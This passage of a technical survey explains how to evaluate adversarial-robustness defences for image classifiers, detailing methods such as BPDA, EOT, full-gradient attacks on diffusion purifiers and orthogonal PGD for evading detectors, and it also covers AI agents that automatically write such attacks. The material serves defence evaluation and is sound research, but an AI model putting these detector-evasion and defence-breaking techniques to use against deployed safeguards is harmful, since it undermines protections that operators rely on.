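Simulated annealing accepts worse changes often at first and less often later. The attack using it gave DLD's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, which the paper treats as the worst case. But the same attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy only to 58.1%, while ordinary Square Attack reduces it to 1.6%. The annealing attack is therefore too weak to test a defence well.

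None of the four rules uses the defence's formulas, which are easy to undo. Within each interval, the lower formula gives values of at most hτ and the upper formula gives values of at least hτ. With the settings above, hτ is 1.8, so a reported 0.6 must come from the lower formula, and the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. A reported 3.9 must come from the upper formula, so the true margin is (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3. An attacker who knows τ and h can convert every answer this way and run ordinary Square Attack on the true margins. The paper's claim that the attacker can't tell which formula applies is true only if the settings are secret. DLD's results therefore apply to attackers who don't know how it works.

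The paper also proves that, against a randomised version of DLD, an attacker who accepts only improvements succeeds with probability at most p raised to the power ⌊(τ − η)/η⌋, where p is the probability of the upper formula and η limits how much one attempt can change the margin. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and η = 0.5, the bound is 0.05%, but in the experiment such an attacker broke 27.7% of the WideResNet's images. The theorem assumes small changes and an initial margin of at least τ, and Square Attack's large early squares can easily violate the first assumption.

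Javeri and colleagues take another approach in their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD). For each input, it computes how the classifier responds to every pixel, then adjusts the reported probabilities so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a misleading direction. The top label stays the same. The researchers compared GCD with earlier defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with at most 1,000 queries each and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. These are the results for Square Attack:

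| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.38% | 112 |
| Noise on the input | 1% | 80.52% | 179 |
| Noise on the scores | 0.6% | 64.09% | 114 |
| Random scaling of the scores | 0% | 47.31% | 91 |
| AAA-sine | 0.1% | 43.41% | 82 |
| GCD | 0% | 30.71% | 11 |

Clean accuracy measures only part of a defence's harm on clean inputs. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the sum of the absolute changes to GCD's probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the other defences. GCD therefore moved about 29% of the probability to other classes on average, which matters to anyone who uses the confidences to decide when to ask a person for help. The average exceeds the optimisation's limit of 0.5, possibly because GCD rescales the probabilities afterwards.

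Javeri and colleagues ran the adaptive test on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet model, with two modified versions of Square Attack. One averages ten outputs per input (EOT), and the other reverses direction when progress stops. The first succeeded on 24.04% of images and the second on 30.12%, which the researchers take as GCD's worst case. Ordinary Square Attack had succeeded on 33.83% in the ℓ∞ test. The paper doesn't state the norm for the adaptive attacks, but if it was the same, both were weaker than the ordinary attack. Averaging could hardly have helped, because GCD always produces the same output for the same input.

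The reversing attack still succeeded less often on GCD than on AAA-sine, where it succeeded for 40.53% of images. But 1,000 queries is a small budget. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, the direction that GCD exposed differed from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. A small step at 28° to the best direction still makes about 88% as much progress, so an attacker with more queries might get much further. A run with 10,000 queries or more would test this.

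### What an attacker with gradients can still do

DLD and GCD change the reported scores but never the top label, so every image that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one. An attacker who has the model's weights can ignore the altered scores, run PGD on the classifier itself and submit the resulting image once.

The published results set an upper limit on white-box robustness. Square Attack reduced the undefended WideResNet to 1.6% accuracy, and the images that fooled it would also fool the version with DLD. That version's robust accuracy against an attacker with gradients is therefore at most 1.6%, not 60.9%. By the same reasoning, GCD on CIFAR-10 is robust on at most 0.62% of the images attacked. Label-only attackers never see the altered scores, and the DLD paper states that its defence makes no difference to them.

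Such a defence may still be useful for a service that keeps its weights private and limits queries, and its developers should limit their claim to that setting. Keeping the weights private gives little protection if the classifier is public. Both papers used ready-made ImageNet networks, which any attacker could download and attack on their own computer.

### Reporting success against the number of queries

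A single success rate at 1,000 queries doesn't show whether the attack had stopped making progress. It is better to plot the share of images broken as the number of queries increases. If Tᵢ is the number of queries needed to break image i, and is infinite when the attack fails, the curve for n images is

$$S(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[T_i\le q\big]$$

Dong and colleagues recommend these curves because the ranking of two defences can change with the strength of the attack. If S(q) is still rising at the last query, its final value applies only to that query budget. An attack may break every image after 100 queries against one defence and after 10,000 against another. An operator who limits queries would prefer the second defence, but both have a robust accuracy of zero in a white-box evaluation.

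Every input submitted to the model should count as a query, including repeats for averaging, label checks and restarts. Iteration counts aren't comparable across attacks, since one iteration uses a single query in Square Attack and 100 in the paired estimator with n = 50. If the 1,000-query limit in the adaptive test of GCD included repeats, averaging ten answers per input would leave only 100 different inputs.

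Average queries per success can be very misleading because the average leaves out failures. In the CIFAR-10 results, Square Attack needed an average of 112 queries on the undefended network and only 11 on GCD. This makes GCD look easier to break, but the attack succeeded there only on the easiest images. A median over all images, with failures counted as more than the query budget, avoids this problem. It would be below 1,000 for the undefended network and "more than 1,000" for GCD.

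### Detecting related queries

A query attack has to submit many similar images, so some defences store past queries and flag a new one that resembles them too closely. These defences can't detect an attacker who prepares an image on another model and submits it once.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) examines three recent detectors whose developers had reported that a strong adaptive attack never succeeded against them. AdvQDet converts each image into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to the stored ones. QPA connects similar queries in a graph and classifies the graph. GWAD examines how each query differs from the previous one.

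The share of queries that a detector flags is a poor measure of robustness. QPA flagged 98.1% of Square Attack's queries at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but the attack still succeeded on 32.5% of 200 ImageNet images. Four restarts with new random seeds raised this to 41.5%. Evaluators should include restarts because detectors can't store queries forever. QPA clears its history every 24 hours, and an attacker can wait for that or open another account. Ali and colleagues also built an attack that disguises the similarity between its queries, which greatly reduced detection by QPA and AdvQDet.

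QPA's developers had tested mostly with ℓ2 attacks, and Square Attack succeeded on only 1.0% of images in that norm. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm, but much of it may come from the larger budget. Their ℓ2 attacks could change an image by at most 1.0, while a change of 0.05 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 size of about 19.

False alarms need as much attention as missed attacks. The AdvQDet paper didn't report a false-positive rate, so Ali and colleagues measured it on photographs of German traffic signs, counting an alarm as false when an image matched one from a different class. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, AdvQDet flagged 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs and 16.4% of the stop signs. At 0.95, the rates were 72.6% and 0.5%. So a detector that works well on varied photographs may be useless where most images look alike.

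When AdvQDet flags a query, it returns the stored label of the most similar earlier image. A false match between two speed-limit signs can give the user the wrong speed limit. This counts in the clean burden B as an accepted input with a wrong label, not as a refusal. Counting only matches between classes also leaves out honest users who send several photographs of the same sign. Flagging them does little harm if they get the right label back, but a system that blocks flagged users would lock them out.

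The false-positive rate should be measured in the unit the operator acts on after an alarm. If the system refuses single queries, the rate is the share of honest queries refused. If it suspends accounts, the rate is the share of honest accounts suspended within a stated period. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per query, an honest customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. They often aren't, for example when a customer sends frames from one video, so the evaluator has to measure the account rate directly.

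The false-positive rate also depends on how many queries the detector stores. The AdvQDet paper estimates that storing 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 GB. If the detector compares each new image with all 100 million stored ones, keeping the false-positive rate below 1% requires unrelated images to match less than about once in ten billion comparisons. Testing with a nearly empty history would therefore greatly underestimate the rate. To set the threshold, the evaluator should replay real accounts' queries in their original order, with the stored history as full as in normal use and cleared on the same schedule.

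## Adapting the attack to the defence

Researchers designed PGD and Square Attack for classifiers in general. A defence can stop both and still have adversarial examples that a better-aimed search would find. To build an adaptive attack, the evaluator works out what stops the standard attacks on one particular defence and changes the attack to get round it. Tramèr and colleagues described how they broke each of their thirteen defences, from the first reading to the final attack. Their accounts suggest this order of work:

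1. Read the paper and the code, and write down why the existing attacks might have failed.
2. Attack the whole system, including anything it does to an image before classifying it.
3. Find the few components that stop the attack, and simplify or replace them when computing gradients.
4. Choose a loss that increases only when the attack gets stronger.
5. Change the optimiser last, with more steps, other step sizes, restarts or a different kind of search.

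A defence's code often contains details missing from its paper. One of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, combines many small classifiers that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. Its developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. The code maps each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1 and takes a logarithm, and the attack's loss then takes another. Rounding errors in these steps probably corrupted the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used a margin loss, which lowered accuracy to under 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes, with five restarts, lowered it to under 5%.

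Another defence compresses each image to its strongest frequency components before classifying it. The developers attacked the classifier alone and showed that compression undid the attack. They claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST digits with up to 55 pixels changed. But every operation in the compression has a usable gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the compression and the classifier together. The median attack then needed to change only 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

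Complicated defences often depend on one or two parts. One defence, built on generative models, scores each class by adding four terms, all computed with random draws. Only one of the terms differed much between classes, so Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on that term and ignored the others. The classifier's accuracy dropped below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, before counting the images that a separate detector caught. Simple attacks like this are easier to fix when they fail, because there are fewer possible causes.

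### Choosing the loss

A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can fail. One of the 2020 defences trains a separate detector for each class, picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and refuses the image if that score is too low. Its developers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3. A change that raises both by 4 increases the loss from 3 to 7, but the system still chooses the correct class, which now scores 9.

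Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class t at a time. If hᵢ is the score from the detector for class i, they first maximised

$$L_t(x')=h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}h_i(x')$$

until class t was slightly ahead of all the others. They then maximised hₜ alone, so that the system would accept the image. With the refusal threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, this lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

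The loss also has to suit how the system chooses a label. In another defence, a network turns the image into a list of features g(x), and the system picks the class whose fixed centre μᵢ is nearest. The developers used the negative distances as scores and attacked with cross-entropy. The top score was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, so the gradient of the cross-entropy practically vanished. This attack left 24% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and rescaling the scores lowered that only to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then minimised ‖g(x) − μₜ‖² for each wrong class t, which moves the features straight towards a wrong centre. Accuracy fell below 0.5%.

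An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. A third defence takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, although the class with the highest average can lose the vote. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they did not need a better loss.

Sometimes an attack fails because of its optimiser, even though its loss is suitable. The paper on ADP, the ensemble whose members learn to give different predictions, reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 against attacks of only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues lowered this to 26% by tripling the step size. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three runs per image. They then used an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards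 the original. Repeating this attack on the images still classified correctly reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Three kinds of useless gradient

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable. They distinguish three forms and match an attack technique to each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence uses an operation such as rounding or JPEG compression, whose output stays constant and then jumps. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real operation when computing the output, but uses a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If a purifier g cleans the image before the classifier f sees it, and g(x) is close to x, the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged. The gradient at a point x̂ is then approximately

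$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(\hat x)}$$

For example, let g round a number to the nearest 0.1 and let f(u) = u². At x̂ = 0.34 the system computes 0.3² = 0.09, and its true gradient is 0. BPDA gives 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, close to the slope without rounding, 0.68. The attack keeps adding small steps to the unrounded number, and once that number passes 0.35, the rounded value jumps to 0.4.

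The stand-in can also copy the shape of the operation. Thermometer encoding, the pixel-value encoding from ICLR 2018, turns each value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced this with a ramp, which turns 0.66 into 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every entry up produces the original code. Their printed formula rounds down, which must be a misprint. On a network with the encoding but without adversarial training, the developers' own attack had reduced accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

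The stand-in should be used only to compute gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was then searching for errors in a different system.

**Random gradients** come from defences that make random choices for each input. A step that helps against one choice may do nothing against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over k independent draws r₁, …, r_k of the defence's randomness:

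$$\hat g=\frac{1}{k}\Big[\nabla_x L(x;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x L(x;r_k)\Big]$$

Here L(x; r) is the loss when the defence makes the random choices r. Ten draws per step were enough to break the 2018 defence that switches off random parts of the network. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, but EOT with many steps reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

The averaging must happen at every step. Mixup inference, for example, is a defence that blends each image with random others before classifying it. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished images, which left about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in each gradient step and lowered accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the blending.

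**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long loop before classification. The gradient is a product with one factor for each pass, so a hundred passes shrink it to about 0.00003 of its size if every factor is 0.9 and multiply it by about 14,000 if every factor is 1.1. Athalye and colleagues avoid the loop by writing the input as h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. If f is the classifier, the attack can then search over z with the gradient of f(h(z)), which doesn't involve g.

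This worked only in part against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. Images from the generator should pass through unchanged, and Athalye and colleagues found some that are close to real MNIST digits but that the classifier mislabels. However, Defense-GAN's imperfect search for the closest image altered them anyway. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. Of the seven defences they broke, Defense-GAN is the only one they broke just partially.

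### Scoring on fresh randomness

Many attacks check the label after every step and stop at the first error. Against a randomised defence, that error may be due to chance. If a system mislabels an image 5% of the time whatever the attacker does, 100 checks have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one error, so an attack that does nothing would appear to succeed almost every time. The evaluator should therefore save the final image, run the defence on it again with new random draws, and count only the new results. Likewise, when choosing among several candidate images, the evaluator should choose with one set of draws and score with another, because the candidate that looked best was probably lucky.

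The threat model then determines the rule for counting the new results as a success or a failure. The table gives the chance that a saved image counts as broken under each of three rules when it causes an error in a share q of fresh runs.

| Rule | Formula | q = 5% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | q | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Ten attempts, one error is enough | 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ | 40.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
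| Ten attempts, all must be errors | q¹⁰ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 34.9% |

The first rule fits an attacker who gets a single try, and the second fits one who can resubmit the image. The third, which Athalye and colleagues used in some tests, is good for proving that an attack is reliable, but it overstates the defence's robustness.

When an attacker can try repeatedly, the evaluator also has to count errors on clean images. The generative classifier mislabelled clean test images 5% to 10% of the time when Tramèr and colleagues submitted them repeatedly. At those rates, ten submissions of a clean image have a 40% to 65% chance of producing at least one error. Averaging over more random draws would make the classifier more consistent but slower. The number of draws is part of the defence, so it should stay fixed throughout the evaluation.

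### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined all the ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two with proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without the weights. They found gradient masking in seven of the remaining nine, which is good evidence that the problem was common among defences at that conference. One of the seven was a detection method whose developers said they had not intended it as a defence.

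Tramèr and colleagues chose from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, and kept only one defence for each idea. They report every defence they selected, so they did not drop any that resisted their attacks. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results. Most of the developers' own evaluations had failed for ordinary reasons, as the table shows. All figures are for CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

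| Defence | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Main fault in the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
| Nearest class centre | 24% | under 0.5% | Unsuitable loss |
| ADP ensemble (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged images instead of gradients |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | One random draw per gradient |
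| Detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Inconsistent loss |

Existing techniques were enough to correct all of these faults. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, had already been tested against a BPDA attack with many restarts, but restarts don't help much when each gradient reflects only one random choice of pixels. Averaging 40 gradients per step accounted for most of the attack's improvement.

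Some defences also made adversarial training worse. ME-Net combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 50%. The stronger attack reduced this to 32%, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. Thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and the system with a detector for each class also did worse than adversarial training alone. The likely cause is again that the attack used in training was too weak. Evaluators should therefore compare any defence that includes adversarial training with adversarial training alone, and attack both equally hard.

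### Purification with diffusion models

Purification is a kind of test-time defence, which does extra work on each input when it arrives. Croce, Gowal and others broke nine test-time defences in a 2022 study, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks written by AI agents. The newer purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds some noise to the incoming image to try to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the model to remove the noise before classification.

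To attack this system properly, the evaluator needs a gradient through every denoising step. The usual method stores all the network's internal values for each step until the gradient is finished, so memory use grows with the number of steps and soon exceeds what a graphics card has. The original evaluation of DiffPure, a leading purifier of this kind, therefore used the adjoint method, which takes little memory but gives only an approximate gradient. That evaluation reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

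Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the full gradient with checkpointing. Their attack runs the purifier once and saves only the image xₜ and the noise zₜ at each step. It then works backwards from the classifier's loss L, recomputing one denoising step D at a time:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

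Because the attack reuses the saved noise, each recomputed step is the same as the original. The graphics card holds the internal values of only one step at a time, but recomputing the steps makes the attack take about twice as long. The saved images still accumulate, but they are small and can be kept in ordinary memory.

Du and colleagues compared full gradients with BPDA on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 random draws per gradient for both. The energy-based purifier in the table moves each image in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards images that a second network rates as more probable. Each figure is based on the classifier's scores averaged over 50 purifications of each image.

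| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, continuous (as in DiffPure) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Diffusion, discrete steps | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

BPDA had worked well on the purifiers of 2018, but here it caused about three quarters fewer errors than full gradients on the continuous diffusion model and almost two thirds fewer on the discrete one. The simple version of BPDA assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged. Even when a purified image looks almost the same as the original, small changes to the input can affect the output quite differently from what this assumption predicts, and the gradient depends on those effects.

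On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, full-gradient attacks cut accuracy with purification from 77% to 22% for the ResNet-50 classifier and from 81% to 34% for WideResNet-50-2. DiffPure's developers had reported 40.9% and 44.4% under attack. However, Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, so the exact 95% intervals run from 14% to 31% and from 25% to 44%. The drop from the reported figure is clear for ResNet-50 but less certain for WideResNet-50-2, and some of either drop could come from testing different images. The full-gradient results on CIFAR-10 are much stronger evidence.

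The experiments also show that scoring affects the measured accuracy. On the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, scoring with a single purification gave 48%, 57% and 58% accuracy in three trials. The earlier DiffAttack paper had reported 46.9% accuracy for the continuous diffusion purifier. Du and colleagues reran the attack, saved its images and scored them with fresh randomness, getting 55.5% accuracy with one purification and 61.6% with 50. They attribute such gaps to stopping at the first lucky error, although the original and rerun results again come from different sets of images.

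Averaging 50 purifications makes the results steadier, but those results then apply to a defence that needs 50 times as much compute. For an operator who purifies each image once, the single-purification results are the relevant ones, and on ImageNet these were 24% and 33%. The choice can matter more in other settings, such as ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where the continuous diffusion purifier had 70.0% accuracy with one purification and 77.7% with 50.

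### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of one network, and combines them with CrossMax, which adjusts the layers' scores for each class and returns one of the middle-ranked ones, so that no single layer can decide the result. The defence did well against AutoAttack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also ran an attack from a blank image towards a class such as "cat", which produced cat-like shapes. Earlier robust networks had behaved the same way, so this seemed to show that the gradients were useful.

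Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They trained the defence with the developers' code and attacked 100 images from each dataset at ε = 8/255. In the table, each PGD row from the third onwards adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
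| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More random draws, adjusted steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including a version of APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The most helpful addition to plain PGD on both datasets was to replace CrossMax with a plain average while making the attack images, then test those images on the real defence. With only 100 images, the final figures could be off by several points, but that is far less than the 51-point gap between AutoAttack and the best attack on CIFAR-10. The cat-like shapes turned out to be poor evidence of robustness, as did ME-Net's gradients, which had also looked meaningful.

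The first version of this re-test ran several attacks in a row and mistakenly measured each one's perturbation budget from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. After k stages a pixel could have changed by up to k × 8/255, and some changes were ten times larger than allowed. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and their claims.

They now save the attack images to disk and score them with a separate script, which loads the original images and the original defence. A script like this can check the size of every change without relying on the attack's records. For a randomised defence, it also makes the fresh random draws.

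### Can software write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Their main argument is that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, for example, only partially broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely, and it could not run directly on many of the other defences they studied, such as detectors.

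That argument is convincing for any fixed program, but it doesn't cover one that reads the defence's code and writes a new attack each time, as a human evaluator does. Agents based on language models can now try this. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave them 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent had to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend that to PGD. A defence counted as broken if the attack reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean inputs.

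The best agent on the published code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 running, made 22 differentiable and found a working FGSM attack for 13. Of its 40 failures, 20 came before the defence was running and another 9 before the agent had a usable gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Getting old research code to run is a software problem that a better programmer would solve. The failures at the last step concern attack design more directly, because the agent had gradients but they didn't lead to a successful attack, and it never found a fix.

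The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so 37% is better read as an early result than as a limit. 100% is not the right target either, because some of the defences may be robust. For example, an adversarially trained network with 87% clean accuracy and 44% accuracy under the best attacks would be just above the benchmark's cut-off.

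Evidence on automating attacks against language models is mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that expert humans still find attacks where automated methods fail. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that invented attack algorithms better than more than 30 existing ones, and argues that every evaluation of a defence should include at least a search by such agents.

The strong form of the 2020 claim no longer holds, because agents break some published defences on their own. Agents are therefore worth running, especially since an attempt in *AutoAdvExBench* cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. If the separate scoring script confirms an agent's attack images, they count as much as a human's. If an attempt fails, the evaluator should report how far the agent got, because an agent that never got the code running has not tested the defence.

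## Attacking defences that detect and reject inputs

An attacker who faces a detector has to do two things with the same altered input: make the classifier wrong and get the detector to accept it. Let d(x) be the detector's score minus the threshold that the evaluator froze before the attack, so that the system refuses an input when d is positive. The attack's success rate over n inputs is then

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq y_i\ \text{ and }\ d(x_i')\le 0\big]$$

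The n inputs should be ones that the system accepted and classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, mistakes the classifier makes without an attack count as successes for the attacker.

Many papers instead report the share of attack inputs that the detector flags, including those that never fooled the classifier. These invented counts for 1,000 attack images show why that can mislead:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
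|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Classified correctly | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

The detector flagged 680 of the 1,000 attack images, a detection rate of 68%, but it stopped only 200 of the 500 errors, or 40%. The other 480 images it flagged had not fooled the classifier. The attack therefore succeeds 30% of the time, whereas multiplying the classifier's 50% error rate by the 32% of attack images that go undetected gives 16%. The detection rate can also make a detector look worse than it is, if the detector accepts most of the attack images that fail to fool the classifier.

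*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) uses the joint criterion and calls it SR@N, the attack's success rate when the detector flags N% of clean inputs. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of images fooled the classifier and the detector flagged none of them, or that all of them fooled it and the detector flagged 6%. The attack code should also use this criterion to choose which image to save. If it saves the one with the highest classifier loss, it may discard a successful image and keep one that the detector flags.

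### Why a weighted sum can fail

Let m be the classifier's margin, which is negative when the classifier is wrong. The attacker needs both m and d to be negative, and the traditional method is to minimise m + λd for some fixed weight λ. Suppose that an input has two features, a and b, which start at 0 and may each change by up to 1, and that

$$m=0.4-a,\qquad d=2a-b-0.5$$

Raising a fools the classifier but also raises the detector's score. Raising b lowers that score, so an attack can succeed, for example at (0.5, 0.8). With λ = 1 the sum is −0.1 + a − b, and minimising it lowers a, which the attack needs to raise. With λ = 0.1 the attack raises a much faster than b, and the detector flags the input before the classifier makes an error. The table shows where each attack ends when each step is 0.1 times the gradient.

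| Attack | End point (a, b) | m | d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (−1, 1) | 1.4 | −3.5 | Accepted but classified correctly |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.1 | (1, 1) | −0.6 | 0.5 | Misclassified but flagged |
| Selective | (0.5, 0.6) | −0.1 | −0.1 | Success after 23 steps |
| Orthogonal | (0.42, 0.84) | −0.02 | −0.5 | Success after 21 steps |

Only weights between 0.3 and 0.5 work here. Even then, the attack has to save the successful point when it reaches it, because it then continues to (1, 1). Bryniarski and colleagues use the term "perturbation waste" for the failure with λ = 1, where the attack pushes the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier is still right. The range of useful weights differs from image to image, and it may change during a single run because real losses are curved, so in the worst case no fixed weight works for the whole run.

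Their selective attack lowers m while the classifier is right and lowers d once the classifier is wrong. This avoids the waste, but the two kinds of step can undo each other. In the example, every detector step lowers a by 0.2, which cancels two classifier steps.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes this conflict. While the classifier is still right, the attack takes the gradient of m and subtracts the part that lies along the gradient of d:

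$$u=\nabla m-\frac{\nabla m\cdot\nabla d}{\|\nabla d\|^{2}}\,\nabla d$$

A small step against u lowers m and leaves d almost unchanged. Once the classifier is wrong, the attack instead lowers d and leaves m almost unchanged. In the example, ∇m is (−1, 0) and ∇d is (2, −1), so u is (−0.2, −0.4), and each step raises a by 0.02 and b by 0.04. The detector's score stays at −0.5. A weighted sum with λ = 0.4 would give the same direction, so the orthogonal attack in effect computes a suitable weight from the gradients at every step.

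The formula printed in the paper, read in the usual notation, subtracts the wrong projection and would change only a in this example, although the paper's text correctly describes the result as orthogonal to the other gradient. The step should use u itself, not its sign, because taking the sign generally destroys the orthogonality.

The attack stops if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because u is then zero. If the gradients partly agree, the subtraction removes a component that would have helped with both conditions.

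### Four image detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that attacks tend to find, then flags images whose internal activations resemble those patterns.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's internal activations.
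- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that sees a transformed version of the image.
- The SPAM detector borrows statistics on neighbouring pixels from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images.

A static test would have made the honeypot defence look very effective. FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.994.

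The next table gives the success rates of the better of the two new attacks, at false-positive rates of 5% and 50%. All the attacks were targeted, with the wrong class chosen at random. The last row is for a defence that rejects inputs at random, assuming that the attack always fools the classifier.

| Detector | Originally reported | ε = 0.01, 5% FPR | ε = 0.01, 50% FPR | ε = 0.031, 5% FPR | ε = 0.031, 50% FPR |
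|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% | 87% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% | 98% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% | 62% |
| Random rejection | – | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% |

At ε = 0.031, all four detectors did worse than random rejection. This is possible because the attack can push an image's score below those of most clean images. Even a threshold that rejects half of all clean images then catches few attacks.

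The evidence is strongest for the honeypot defence and DLA, whose developers checked the attack images and confirmed that they worked. For SPAM, the researchers rewrote the detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, so they tested the pixel statistics more than the published system. The paper's text also reports more than 99.9% success against the honeypot defence at a 50% false-positive rate, but its results show 92–93%.

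Neither attack was always better, so an evaluator should run both. On DLA at ε = 0.01 and a 5% false-positive rate, the selective attack succeeded on 83% of images and the orthogonal one on 37%. On the honeypot defence at a 50% false-positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded on 93% and the selective one on 50.5%. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

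### "The Odds are Odd"

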